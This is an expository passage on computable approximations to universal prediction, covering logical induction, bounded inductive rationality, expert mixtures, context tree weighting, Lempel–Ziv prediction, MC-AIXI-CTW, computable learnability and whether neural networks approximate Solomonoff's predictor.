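If the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day, because each share gains 50 cents once the proof is published. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If "A or B" has a proof but neither A nor B does, a trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10.

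The logical induction criterion relaxes a requirement from a traditional argument for the laws of probability, that a rational person never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Only someone who knew every logical truth could avoid all such bets, so the criterion requires protection only against betting strategies that a fast program can find.

Traders must also vary their orders continuously as prices change. The statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", which is Putnam's construction in another form, shows why. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, a balancing price always exists, and for this statement it is so close to 50 cents that no trader can profit from the difference. The inductor still incurs about one bit of log loss on each day's version of the statement, but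 this does not violate the criterion.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit places no order that day. On day $n$, only the first $n$ traders on the list take part.

The algorithm then limits the traders' losses. For each budget of $b=1,2,3,\dots$ dollars, it copies each trader and scales down the orders so that the copy cannot lose more than $b$ dollars in any world that agrees with the theorems published so far. It gives the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ weight $2^{-k-b}$ and adds up all the weighted orders as if they came from one trading firm, which can lose at most 2 dollars in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains.

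Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. For a single statement, let $T(p)$ be the number of shares that the firm orders at price $p$, with sales counted as negative. The adjustment

$$p\mapsto\max\bigl(0,\min(1,\;p+T(p))\bigr)$$

raises the price if the firm wants to buy and lowers it if the firm wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some price stays the same under this adjustment, and likewise some list of prices when there are many statements. At that price the firm either does not trade, buys at 1 dollar or sells at 0, and none of these can make money.

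For example, suppose that one trader orders $0.9-p$ shares and has weight 1/2, while another orders $0.3-p$ shares and has weight 1/4. At a price of 70 cents, the first buys 0.1 shares after weighting and the second sells 0.1, so the orders cancel. If the theorem prover later refutes the statement, the first trader loses money and has less influence on later prices as its budget runs out.

The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The firm therefore gains less than 1 dollar over all days and does not exploit the market, so no polynomial-time trader does either.

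### What follows from the criterion

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the paper, gives the general argument. If a fast program can detect a pattern among mathematical truths and the prices never come to reflect it, some trader can use the pattern to make unlimited money. The main properties of logical inductors follow from arguments of this kind.

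The price of every statement converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also satisfy the laws of probability.

Prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and computing its $n$th output takes a very long time. The statement that the $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down, and its price on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the individual proofs are. The sum of the separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 also approaches 1, even while nobody knows which output is correct. If no fast program can distinguish very distant digits of π from random ones, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for such digits.

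The prices are also calibrated, in a limited sense. If an inductor gives infinitely many statements in an easily generated sequence a probability of about 80 per cent, then about 80 per cent of them are true, provided that this frequency converges. It may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where the statements in each group are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A probability of 50 per cent is correct for each statement, but after a billion true ones in a row the forecaster looks badly calibrated.

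Logical induction also reproduces Solomonoff's guarantee in the limit. One can add symbols to the language that stand for the bits of an unknown sequence and about which the axioms say nothing. If $\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)$ is the limiting price of the statement that the sequence begins with $x$, then for some positive constant $C$,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)\ge C\,M(x).$$

Because the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's prior, they have bounded regret against every computable predictor. Solomonoff's prior does not dominate the limiting prices for any constant, because it assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences that answer every question of arithmetic consistently, while the limiting prices assign that set positive probability.

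But these limiting prices, like Solomonoff's forecasts, are only limit-computable, so Putnam's construction still defeats any program that forecasts using a particular day's prices.

### How long the long run is

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and call the running time "abysmal". They give no formula for it because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The price search alone is infeasible by brute force, since there are more than $10^{200}$ ways to price 100 statements even in whole cents.

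Another problem is how long some traders take to start trading. If the list runs through programs in order of length, a trader that takes 100 bits to write down is roughly number $2^{100}$ and places no orders before about day $10^{30}$. This delay is much like the factor of $2^l$ in Levin search.

The proof does imply one finite limit. The firm gains less than 1 dollar, and all its other traders together lose at most 2, so the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can never gain more than

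$$3\times2^{k+b}\text{ dollars.}$$

For trader number 100 with a budget of 1 dollar, that is about $8\times10^{30}$ dollars. This bound grows in proportion to $1/w$, as the bounds for single-hypothesis predictors do, whereas Solomonoff's regret bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. It also limits only the money that a trader can make from bad prices, not how long the bad prices last, because a trader on a budget may have to wait for a proof before it can bet again.

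Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor has computable deadlines, where a deadline is a day after which the price of a provable statement stays within a given margin of 1. If a program could compute a deadline for every provable statement and every margin, one could take any statement and search at the same time for a proof and for a missed deadline. The first search would succeed if the statement is provable, and the second would succeed if it is not, because the price of an unprovable statement converges to a value below 1 and so eventually misses some deadline. A program could therefore decide which statements are provable, which is impossible.

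The criterion itself is even more permissive, because changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. An algorithm that produces nonsense for the first $10^{100}$ days can therefore satisfy the criterion and every theorem that follows from it.

### Is the criterion the real contribution?

Garrabrant and colleagues would reply that the algorithm only shows that the criterion can be met. They compare it with Solomonoff's theory, which is also impractical, rather than with methods in use. They listed desirable properties that earlier writers had proposed and designed the algorithm to have two of them: computability and resistance to exploitation by fast traders. Ten others then followed. The theorems assume only the criterion, so a faster algorithm that met it would have the same properties. Admitting only traders that run in linear time would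 also give a less capable inductor that needs less computation.

This is a good defence of logical induction as a theory, because it shows that a computable and very general reasoner can be analysed mathematically, despite Legg's pessimism. But it does not help someone who wants a guarantee for an algorithm that will run for a limited time. A proof that the algorithm meets the criterion does not guarantee anything about the days on which anyone will use it, and the limit of $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars applies only to one particular algorithm. Solomonoff's theorem does limit the total error from the first bit onwards, but nobody can run the predictor it describes.

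*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two gaps in the theory of logical induction that further work could fill: it sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can achieve, and it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the 2016 criterion as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Its example is a program that must estimate, before finding a proof either way, whether another program will cooperate.

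### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. An agent repeatedly chooses from a set of options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

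- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to follow the hypothesis's advice in some rounds as a test, and over those tests the total shortfall of rewards below promises must grow without limit.

Suppose the agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 or an alternative that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always want to make the other one. Under the two conditions, the agent learns to take the sure payment in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly when followed, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate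 is at least 0.5, and by the first condition its average reward must also be at least 0.5.

The algorithm holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The winner determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record is eventually tested again.

This method needs far less time than logical induction. If the hypotheses take time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent needs only $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such agent can run within the time limit of its hypotheses, so this running time is almost the best possible.

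The guarantees still hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could give people the odds at which to bet on a particular unproved conjecture. Their agent learns to treat unpredictable digits of π as fair coin tosses, but it is not guaranteed to do so at the start.

Learning might take a very long time with such an allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis number $i$ receives $1/(t\,i^2)$ in round $t$, so the thousandth hypothesis would need more than $10^{217{,}000}$ rounds to save enough for a bid of 0.5. The theorem also holds with $\sqrt t$ in place of $t$, which cuts this to about 60 billion rounds. But the total allowance limits the agent's overestimation, so a more generous allowance weakens the guarantee that its estimates are realistic after any given number of rounds.

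## What is gained by giving up universality?

A predictor that only has to do nearly as well as a limited set of other predictors can be fast and still have a guarantee for every sequence of every length. The best-known example, context tree weighting, averages over too many models to list, yet needs only a few dozen calculations per bit. But it never learns some patterns that a short program can generate. Limiting the comparison set also doesn't always yield an algorithm, because some small classes are learnable in the statistical sense even though no program can learn them.

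### Predicting with expert advice

Suppose a forecaster has a list of $N$ programs, called experts, and each gives a probability for the next bit. The forecaster starts with a weight of $1/N$ on each expert and predicts with the mixture. By dominance, the regret against the best expert is at most $\log_2 N$ bits on every sequence. With 1,000 experts, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence is. Each step only requires running the experts and updating 1,000 weights.

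Sometimes different experts do best at different times. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, describe a mixture over sequences of experts, in which the chance of changing experts at step $t$ is $1/t$. Against any plan that changes experts $m$ times in $n$ steps, its regret is at most

$$(m+1)\,(\log_2 N+\log_2 n)\text{ bits.}$$

For three changes in a million steps, with 1,000 experts, the limit is about 120 bits. The work per step is still proportional to $N$.

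These predictors are computable, so Putnam's construction still gives a sequence on which they lose at least one bit at every step. But the regret bound holds on that sequence too. After a million steps, the simple mixture has lost at least a million bits, and the best expert on its list has lost at most about 10 bits fewer. The bound covers only experts on the list, and the program that predicts the sequence perfectly is not one of them.

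For losses between 0 and 1, such as one point for each wrong guess, the regret usually has to grow with the number of steps $T$. The standard method, which Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk developed around 1990, multiplies an expert's weight by $e^{-r\ell}$ whenever the expert has a loss of $\ell$. The forecaster then follows an expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights. If the best expert's total loss is $L$, the total weight never falls below $e^{-rL}/N$. When the forecaster's expected loss at a step is $\bar\ell$, the total weight shrinks to at most $e^{-r\bar\ell+r^2/8}$ times its previous value. Combining the two facts gives

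$$\text{expected regret}\le\frac{\ln N}{r}+\frac{rT}{8},$$

and the best choice of $r$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. With 1,000 experts and a million guesses, the forecaster expects at most about 1,860 more mistakes than the best expert makes, or 0.19 per cent of the guesses.

The random draw is necessary because an adversary who could predict the guesses could make all of them wrong, while one of the two experts "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is also unavoidable. On a million fair coin tosses, every forecaster makes 500,000 mistakes on average, but the better of those two experts makes about 400 fewer. The formula's upper bound on expected regret in this case is 589 mistakes.

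### Context tree weighting

If an algorithm can reuse calculations across experts, the list can include far more experts than a computer could run one by one. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens showed this in 1995 with context tree weighting. Its experts are context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones and may use more of them in some situations than in others. For example, one tree uses one probability for the next bit if the last bit was 1, another if the last two bits were 10, and a third if they were 00. These three contexts are the leaves of the tree.

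There are 5 trees that use at most the last two bits and 458,330 that use at most the last five. For a maximum depth of 20, the number of trees has more than 185,000 digits.

Each leaf needs a probability, which the algorithm estimates from the bits that have followed that context. After $a$ 0s and $b$ 1s, the estimated probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

This rule is Laplace's rule with one half, instead of one, added to each count. On any $n$ bits, its log loss exceeds that of the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight by at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits.

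Two trees that share a leaf make the same forecasts there, so the algorithm calculates them only once. For each context $s$ of up to $D$ bits, let $E_s$ be the probability that the estimator gives to all the bits that have followed $s$. The algorithm then computes

$$P_s=\tfrac12E_s+\tfrac12P_{0s}P_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the same context extended one bit further into the past. For contexts of the maximum length $D$, $P_s$ is simply $E_s$. The first term treats older bits as irrelevant after $s$, and the second looks at one more of them. Multiplying out the formula for the empty context gives one term for every tree of depth up to $D$, so the result is exactly the mixture over all the trees. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the recent past. There is one of these for each length from 0 to $D$, so the algorithm makes $D+1$ updates per bit.

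In an example with maximum depth 1, the bits 1010 follow a 0. A 1 followed a 0 twice, and the estimator gives those two 1s probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$. The two 0s that followed 1s also get 3/8, so the tree with two leaves gives the sequence probability 9/64, while the tree that ignores context gives it 3/128. The two-leaf tree now has 6/7 of the weight, and the mixture forecasts a 1 next with probability 11/14, or about 79 per cent. Over the first hundred bits of this pattern, the mixture loses about 8 bits, compared with 103 for Laplace's rule.

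### What a million bits cost

In the mixture, a tree has weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. Adding the cost of estimating the probabilities at $\ell$ leaves gives the regret bound for $n$ bits, when $n$ is at least $\ell$:

$$\text{regret}\le\Gamma+\ell\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{\ell}+1\right).$$

A tree with 8 leaves has 7 branching points and so 15 nodes. If none of the leaves is at the maximum depth, $\Gamma$ is 15 bits. With a million bits of data, the average leaf covers 125,000 of them, and the formula allows about 9.5 bits of extra loss per leaf, or 75.7 bits for all 8. The total is $15+75.7$, or about 91 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol. Using the forecasts to compress a file adds at most 2 bits.

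If this tree generated the data, the expected cumulative squared error is at most $\tfrac12\ln 2$ times the regret bound, or about 31, so on average at most about 3,100 of the million forecasts are off by 0.1 or more. Anyone can calculate these figures in advance for any tree, whereas Solomonoff's bound contains the incomputable $K(\mu)$. The regret bound also holds for every sequence, even when the comparison is with the tree and probabilities that fit that sequence best in hindsight.

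It does grow slowly with the data, reaching 131 bits after a billion symbols, because each of the eight probabilities can be any number between 0 and 1, and more data gives a more precise estimate of it. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) notes that this growth rate matches a lower limit that Jorma Rissanen proved, so no other method could do much better on these sources.

Veness and colleagues improved the algorithm by letting each context switch between its two options over time. The new version still takes time proportional to $D$ per bit, and it compressed a standard collection of test files consistently better than the original. Researchers still use the original method. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026), for example, uses it to build predictors for sequences with more than two symbols.

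### Simple patterns that it never learns

Suppose the maximum depth is 48 and the sequence repeats a block of 100 zeros followed by a 1. After 48 zeros, the context is the same at every step until the 1, so the algorithm has no way to distinguish a 1 that is due now from one due in 50 steps. This context occurs 53 times per block and is followed by a 1 once, so the predicted probability of a 1 settles near 1/53. The predictor loses about 7 bits on every block forever, although Legg's short program for repeating blocks would learn the sequence completely.

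A greater depth would fix this example but not the next, which consists of the positive integers written in binary, one after another: 1 10 11 100 101... A very short program prints this sequence, a binary version of one that David Champernowne published in 1933. In the long run, every string of a given length occurs in it equally often. Any context of up to $D$ bits is therefore followed by 0s and 1s equally often, and all the forecasts approach one half, whatever $D$ is. Context tree weighting eventually loses about one bit per symbol, while Solomonoff's predictor loses only a fixed number of bits in total.

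Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting as an efficient approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. The two are similar in design, since both are mixtures that favour simple hypotheses. But context tree weighting is not an approximation in Li and Teng's sense, because its expected log loss exceeds the universal mixture's by an amount that grows without limit.

Even within the class, some simple rules take a lot of data to learn. Suppose the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.9 if the last 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0.1 otherwise. A context tree needs a separate leaf for each of the $2^{20}$ possible contexts. Until there are more than a million bits of data, the regret bound gives a weaker guarantee than always forecasting one half, which loses one bit per symbol.

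### Lempel–Ziv prediction

A fixed depth is not essential. The Lempel–Ziv method of 1978, a basis of many file compressors, cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that has not yet been a phrase. It cuts 1011010100010 into

$$1\mid 0\mid 11\mid 01\mid 010\mid 00\mid 10.$$

The phrases form a tree that grows with the data. The predictor starts at the root with each new phrase, follows the bits as they arrive and counts how earlier phrases continued from the same point. Suppose the next phrase begins with a 0. Among the earlier phrases that began with a 0 and went on, two continued with a 1 and one with a 0. The estimator from context tree weighting then gives a 1 a probability of 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent.

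In 1992, Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman proved that a single randomised predictor based on Lempel–Ziv phrases eventually makes as small a share of mistakes as the best finite-state predictor, however many states that predictor has. A finite-state predictor has a fixed number of internal states, makes a fixed guess in each and moves to a new state according to the bit it sees. The result holds for every infinite sequence, with no assumption about the source.

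Convergence is slow because the predictor has to gather new statistics at every node of a growing tree. Compared with predictors that look back a fixed number of bits, the bound on its excess fraction of mistakes shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Ignoring the constant factor, that is 0.22 after a million bits and still 0.16 after a trillion. The comparison class is also limited. On Champernowne's sequence, every finite-state predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, so matching the best of them is no better than guessing at random.

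Naomi Sagan and Tsachy Weissman returned to the method in 2024 with a family of predictors that give probabilities instead of single guesses. They proved that each predictor's log loss per symbol converges to the number of bits per symbol that Lempel–Ziv compression uses, at the same rate for all sequences. They also tried the predictors on compressing, generating and classifying data.

### MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent built on context trees

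*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) uses context tree weighting to build an agent modelled on AIXI. It replaces every uncomputable part of AIXI.

| AIXI | MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|
| mixture over all computable environments | mixture over context trees, with one set of trees for each bit of the observation and reward |
| prior weight $2^{-K}$ | prior weight $2^{-\Gamma}$ |
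| exact average over all possible futures | random sample of futures, concentrated on promising actions |
| planning for the agent's whole life | planning 2 to 12 steps ahead |
| exploration when its expected benefit is large enough | some random actions as well, less often as time passes |

The agent learned eight small games without being told the rules, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a version of poker with three cards. It came close to the best possible play on all of them, taking between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per action. It matched or beat two earlier agents. One of them, Active-LZ, uses Lempel–Ziv prediction and is proven to eventually act optimally in similar environments, but it learned much more slowly.

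The games were very simple, but some still needed a lot of experience. Three-card poker took five million rounds. A planner that compared only the possible first actions, and assumed random play afterwards, did about as well on most of the games, so these games tested the learned model more than the planning. In a harder test, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable.

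A restricted form of AIXI's prediction theorem still holds. If the environment's responses depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, always in the same way, and the trees are deep enough to represent this, the total squared prediction error grows at most logarithmically with time. Veness and colleagues prove a similar limit for the agent's estimates of a fixed policy's reward. If one tree with 8 leaves describes the environment, rewards are at most 1 and the agent looks four steps ahead, the average squared error over a million steps is at most about 0.012. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 in a total reward of up to 4.

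The theorem about optimal behaviour transfers less well. It requires that the environment let the agent recover from every mistake, that the list of models be countable, and that the agent plan exactly over its whole life. Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for the actual agent "isn't completely rigorous", because its trees contain probabilities that vary continuously. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

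### Small classes that no program can learn

Experts and context trees come with an algorithm because a program can run the hypotheses and add up their forecasts. A class can be statistically small even if no program can do this for it.

In the standard model of statistical learning, a learner receives randomly chosen items, here whole numbers, each labeled 0 or 1. It must output a rule that labels new items almost as well as the best rule in a given class. The class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner achieves any desired accuracy with high probability, given enough examples. This is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, and the learner then only has to choose the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the examples. But the theorem does not require that a program can make this choice.

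*On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) added that requirement. In one of the paper's classes, rule $i$ gives label 1 to the number $2i$, and also to $2i+1$ if program $i$ halts when given its own number as input. A learner that must output a rule from this class may have to know whether a program halts. A learner allowed to output other rules can avoid the problem by searching through all rules that give label 1 to at most two numbers.

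Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, proved that such a way out does not always exist. The proof uses the rules

$$h_s(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if program }x\text{ halts on input }x\text{ within }s\text{ steps},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Increasing $s$ can only turn 0s into 1s. If one rule labels two items 1 and 0, no other rule can label them 0 and 1. So no two items can receive all four possible pairs of labels, and the VC dimension is 1. When some rule fits all the examples, a program can find the smallest $s$ that fits them by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. About 300 examples are then enough for a 95 per cent chance of an error rate below 1 per cent.

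The difficulty arises when the examples contain errors, because the learner must return an answer even if no rule fits. Suppose a program could learn the whole class in this setting. Given a large enough set of items, one can run the program on samples from half of the set and find labels for the rest that it gets badly wrong. The program would have to do well on any labelling produced by a rule in the class, so this method gives a program that takes any large enough set of items and finds a labelling that no rule in the class produces.

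A standard theorem of computability lets us write a set of programs that can each use the numbers of all the programs in the set. Each program computes the supposedly impossible labelling of those numbers and halts on its own number exactly when that number's label is 1. For a large enough $s$, the rule $h_s$ then produces the impossible labelling, which is a contradiction. Like Putnam's sequence, these programs run a computable method and then act so that its output is wrong.

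*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition for computable learning. For some number $k$, a program must be able to output, for any $k$ items, a labelling that no rule in the class produces. A finite VC dimension guarantees only that such labellings exist. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) extends this kind of condition to problems with more than two labels.

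Delle Rose and colleagues also built a class of rules that a program can learn using only rules from the class, but no computable function bounds how many examples such a program needs. Logical induction has the same defect, since no program can calculate when its prices become reliable.

Another of their classes fails the condition even though no two of its rules give label 1 to the same item. If the labels follow one of these rules exactly and arrive one at a time, a learner can make at most one mistake. It guesses 0 until it is wrong, searches for the only rule that gives that item a 1, and uses that rule from then on. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) reports more generally that if a program can list the rules in a class, and some learner can keep its mistakes below a fixed number on error-free labels, then a computable learner can too. So whether a program can learn a class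 depends on the task as well as the class.

All these counterexamples depend on how one numbers the programs, and nobody would choose such classes for a practical problem. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, a program can learn every learnable class whose definition does not depend on such an arbitrary numbering. The theorem does not limit the program's running time, so the program may still be far too slow to use.

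## Can trained neural networks be analysed as approximate universal predictors?

A neural network trained to minimise log loss on many sources tends towards the mixture predictor for its training data. In settings small enough to compute that mixture exactly, trained networks match it closely. Nobody has proved that a language model comes close to Solomonoff's predictor, and one published attempt at a proof would apply equally to Laplace's rule. The strongest guarantees for trained networks depend on how compressible the networks are and do not require them to be universal predictors.

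### Why training leads to a mixture

Suppose we generate each training sequence by flipping a new coin, whose chance of landing on 1 is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Three quarters of the sequences that begin 11 continue with another 1, because coins biased towards 1 produce that start more often. A network that forecasts 3/4 after 11 has an average loss of 0.81 bits at that step, and any other forecast has a higher average loss. The same reasoning applies after every other start, so Laplace's rule of succession, which is the mixture over all these coins, has the lowest possible average loss.

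For any other collection of sources, predicting with their mixture also gives the lowest loss. Reducing the loss during training therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian forecasts, although nobody programmed Bayes's rule into it. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new coin only through its internal activity as it reads the tosses. Researchers call this in-context learning.

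*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that confirm this in simple cases. Most use LSTMs, which process one symbol at a time and keep a running memory, or transformers, the design behind today's language models, which have access to all the earlier symbols. In one early experiment, LSTMs trained on coin tosses gave the same forecasts as exact Bayesian calculation, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails.

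A harder test used coins whose bias changes at hidden times. The partition tree weighting algorithm calculates the exact mixture for such data. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total log loss differed from the algorithm's by only about 0.014 bits. This difference effectively measures the approximation gap η, which nobody can measure for a language model. By Li and Teng's bounds, a gap this small ensures good forecasts on average but guarantees little for rare sources.

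### What the argument assumes

The network must be able to represent the mixture, and computing time is one limit on this. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each symbol it reads, and an exact mixture over programs can take far more. Training can do some of this calculation in advance. In an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a transformer with 270 million parameters learned to imitate a chess engine's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. It then solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles without explicit search through possible moves, though it did not fully match the engine. But no amount of training would let a fast network predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a new seed.

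The training method must also find the right parameters. The best predictor has the lowest expected log loss, but gradually adjusting the parameters is not guaranteed to reach it.

The argument also needs unlimited data. On a finite training set, the predictor with the lowest loss is one that has memorised the set and gives every other sequence probability zero. Real networks usually predict new sequences better than that, but the reason must lie in their design and training method, which the argument leaves out.

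Finally, the sources a network predicts in use must be among those it was trained on. Two networks with equally low training loss can behave quite differently outside the training distribution. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gap to limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimisation, and they list finding practical bounds on its size as an open problem.

### Training on the output of random programs

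If training leads to the mixture for the training data, then training on the output of random programs should lead towards Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to try this, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. Each program turns up with exactly the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it, so sampling from the prior in this way is easy in principle, even though calculating its probabilities is impossible. Some programs run forever, however, so the experiment needed time limits.

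The programs were written in a language with seven instructions. Each ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells, and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled from a distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that changing the distribution preserves universality if the new one is a computable probability measure that gives every finite program a positive probability and every single infinite input a probability of zero. The result is then Solomonoff's prior for some other reference machine.

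This theorem concerns programs without a time limit. With the limits in the experiment, even a perfectly trained network would reach only a computable approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, and Putnam's construction would produce a sequence that it fails to predict.

The experiment compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes. They were transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks, and simple recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape as added memory. Each network trained for 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences in total. The largest transformer had only six layers.

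Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on two other kinds of data. The first came from random context trees up to 24 bits deep, so context tree weighting gives the exact mixture. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched that algorithm's total loss over 256 bits, and the transformer's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the algorithm's. The second came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and the largest transformer did best on these.

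Larger networks again did better on the output of random programs. Calculating the exact mixture would have taken too much computation, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. For each sequence, they took the program that had generated it, removed the redundant instructions and calculated minus the logarithm of the shortened program's prior probability. By dominance, the exact mixture's loss is no greater than this value. All the networks had a loss below the bound, although they were not given the program. This shows that they learned a lot about the data, but the bound is too loose to show how close they came to the mixture.

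The networks trained on random programs also transferred some of what they learned to the other data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the context trees. However, the baseline was a predictor that gives every symbol equal probability, and the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small.

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed even on the context-tree data, where they had matched the exact mixture. The LSTMs declined more gradually. Context tree weighting works at any length, so a transformer can match it almost perfectly on 256 symbols and diverge from it soon afterwards. The likely cause is the way these transformers encoded each symbol's position, since they had never seen a position beyond 256. A different encoding might help, but a low training loss does not show whether a model will work on longer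 sequences.

Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. Their results on context trees are strong evidence that training can produce a particular Bayesian mixture, but their results on random programs show only that the approach is feasible on a small scale.

### Passing noise through random networks

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the random programs with random neural networks. An LSTM with random parameters turns noise into text with some regularities, such as recurring characters. Another random LSTM can then process that text, and this step can be repeated. Bloem trained a transformer on 512-character sequences made this way, then tested it on real data it had not been trained on.

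Each extra pass can only widen the range of patterns, up to a constant factor, because a random network has some chance of copying its input unchanged. Bloem also proves that enough passes can imitate any fixed number of steps of a universal machine, because a random network has a positive probability $p$ of carrying out one step, so $n$ steps have a probability of about $p^n$.

Even if $p$ were as large as one in a million, each step would add about 20 bits to the regret bound. A program that runs for 1,000 steps would have a bound of about 20,000 bits, however short it was. Under a speed prior, 1,000 steps add only about 10 bits. Bloem points out that the constant shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the theorem does not show that the method dominates Solomonoff's prior in the limit.

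The experiments are more encouraging than this bound. On all six simple test data sets, the transformer did better than chance without any further training, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. Bloem also compared the transformer with a stronger baseline than chance, a Markov model that predicts each character from up to five preceding ones and learns their statistics from the test sequence itself. The transformer beat this model on some data sets but not on others. When Bloem then trained the transformer on real data, it learned faster and generalised better than one without the artificial training.

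Bloem describes the method as a way to replace scarce data with computation. That benefit does not require the network to be a universal predictor, as long as some patterns in the artificial data also occur in real data.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Some researchers argue that training on human text has a similar effect to training on the output of random programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large and varied collection of text, code and mathematics acts as a "highly biased but approximately universal distribution". On this view, ordinary language models may be among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff's predictor so far.

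In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. They give evidence for this but do not prove it. Neural networks can in principle imitate any Turing machine, and large untrained networks often contain smaller ones that can learn a task well when trained alone. Young and Witbrock suggest that a network might therefore hold many programs and give more weight to those that fit the data.

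One mechanism Young and Witbrock propose is averaging the parameters of networks that each imitate a different program. However, this can give different forecasts from averaging the networks' forecasts. Two networks that differ only in the order of their internal units make identical forecasts, but a network with the average of their parameters may behave quite differently. Young and Witbrock note that the imitated programs would have to use the same units for their memory. They also report evidence against the hypothesis, including the failure on longer sequences and poor results on tasks that need more than a fixed amount of memory. One of their alternatives is that transformers resemble mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite-state machines.

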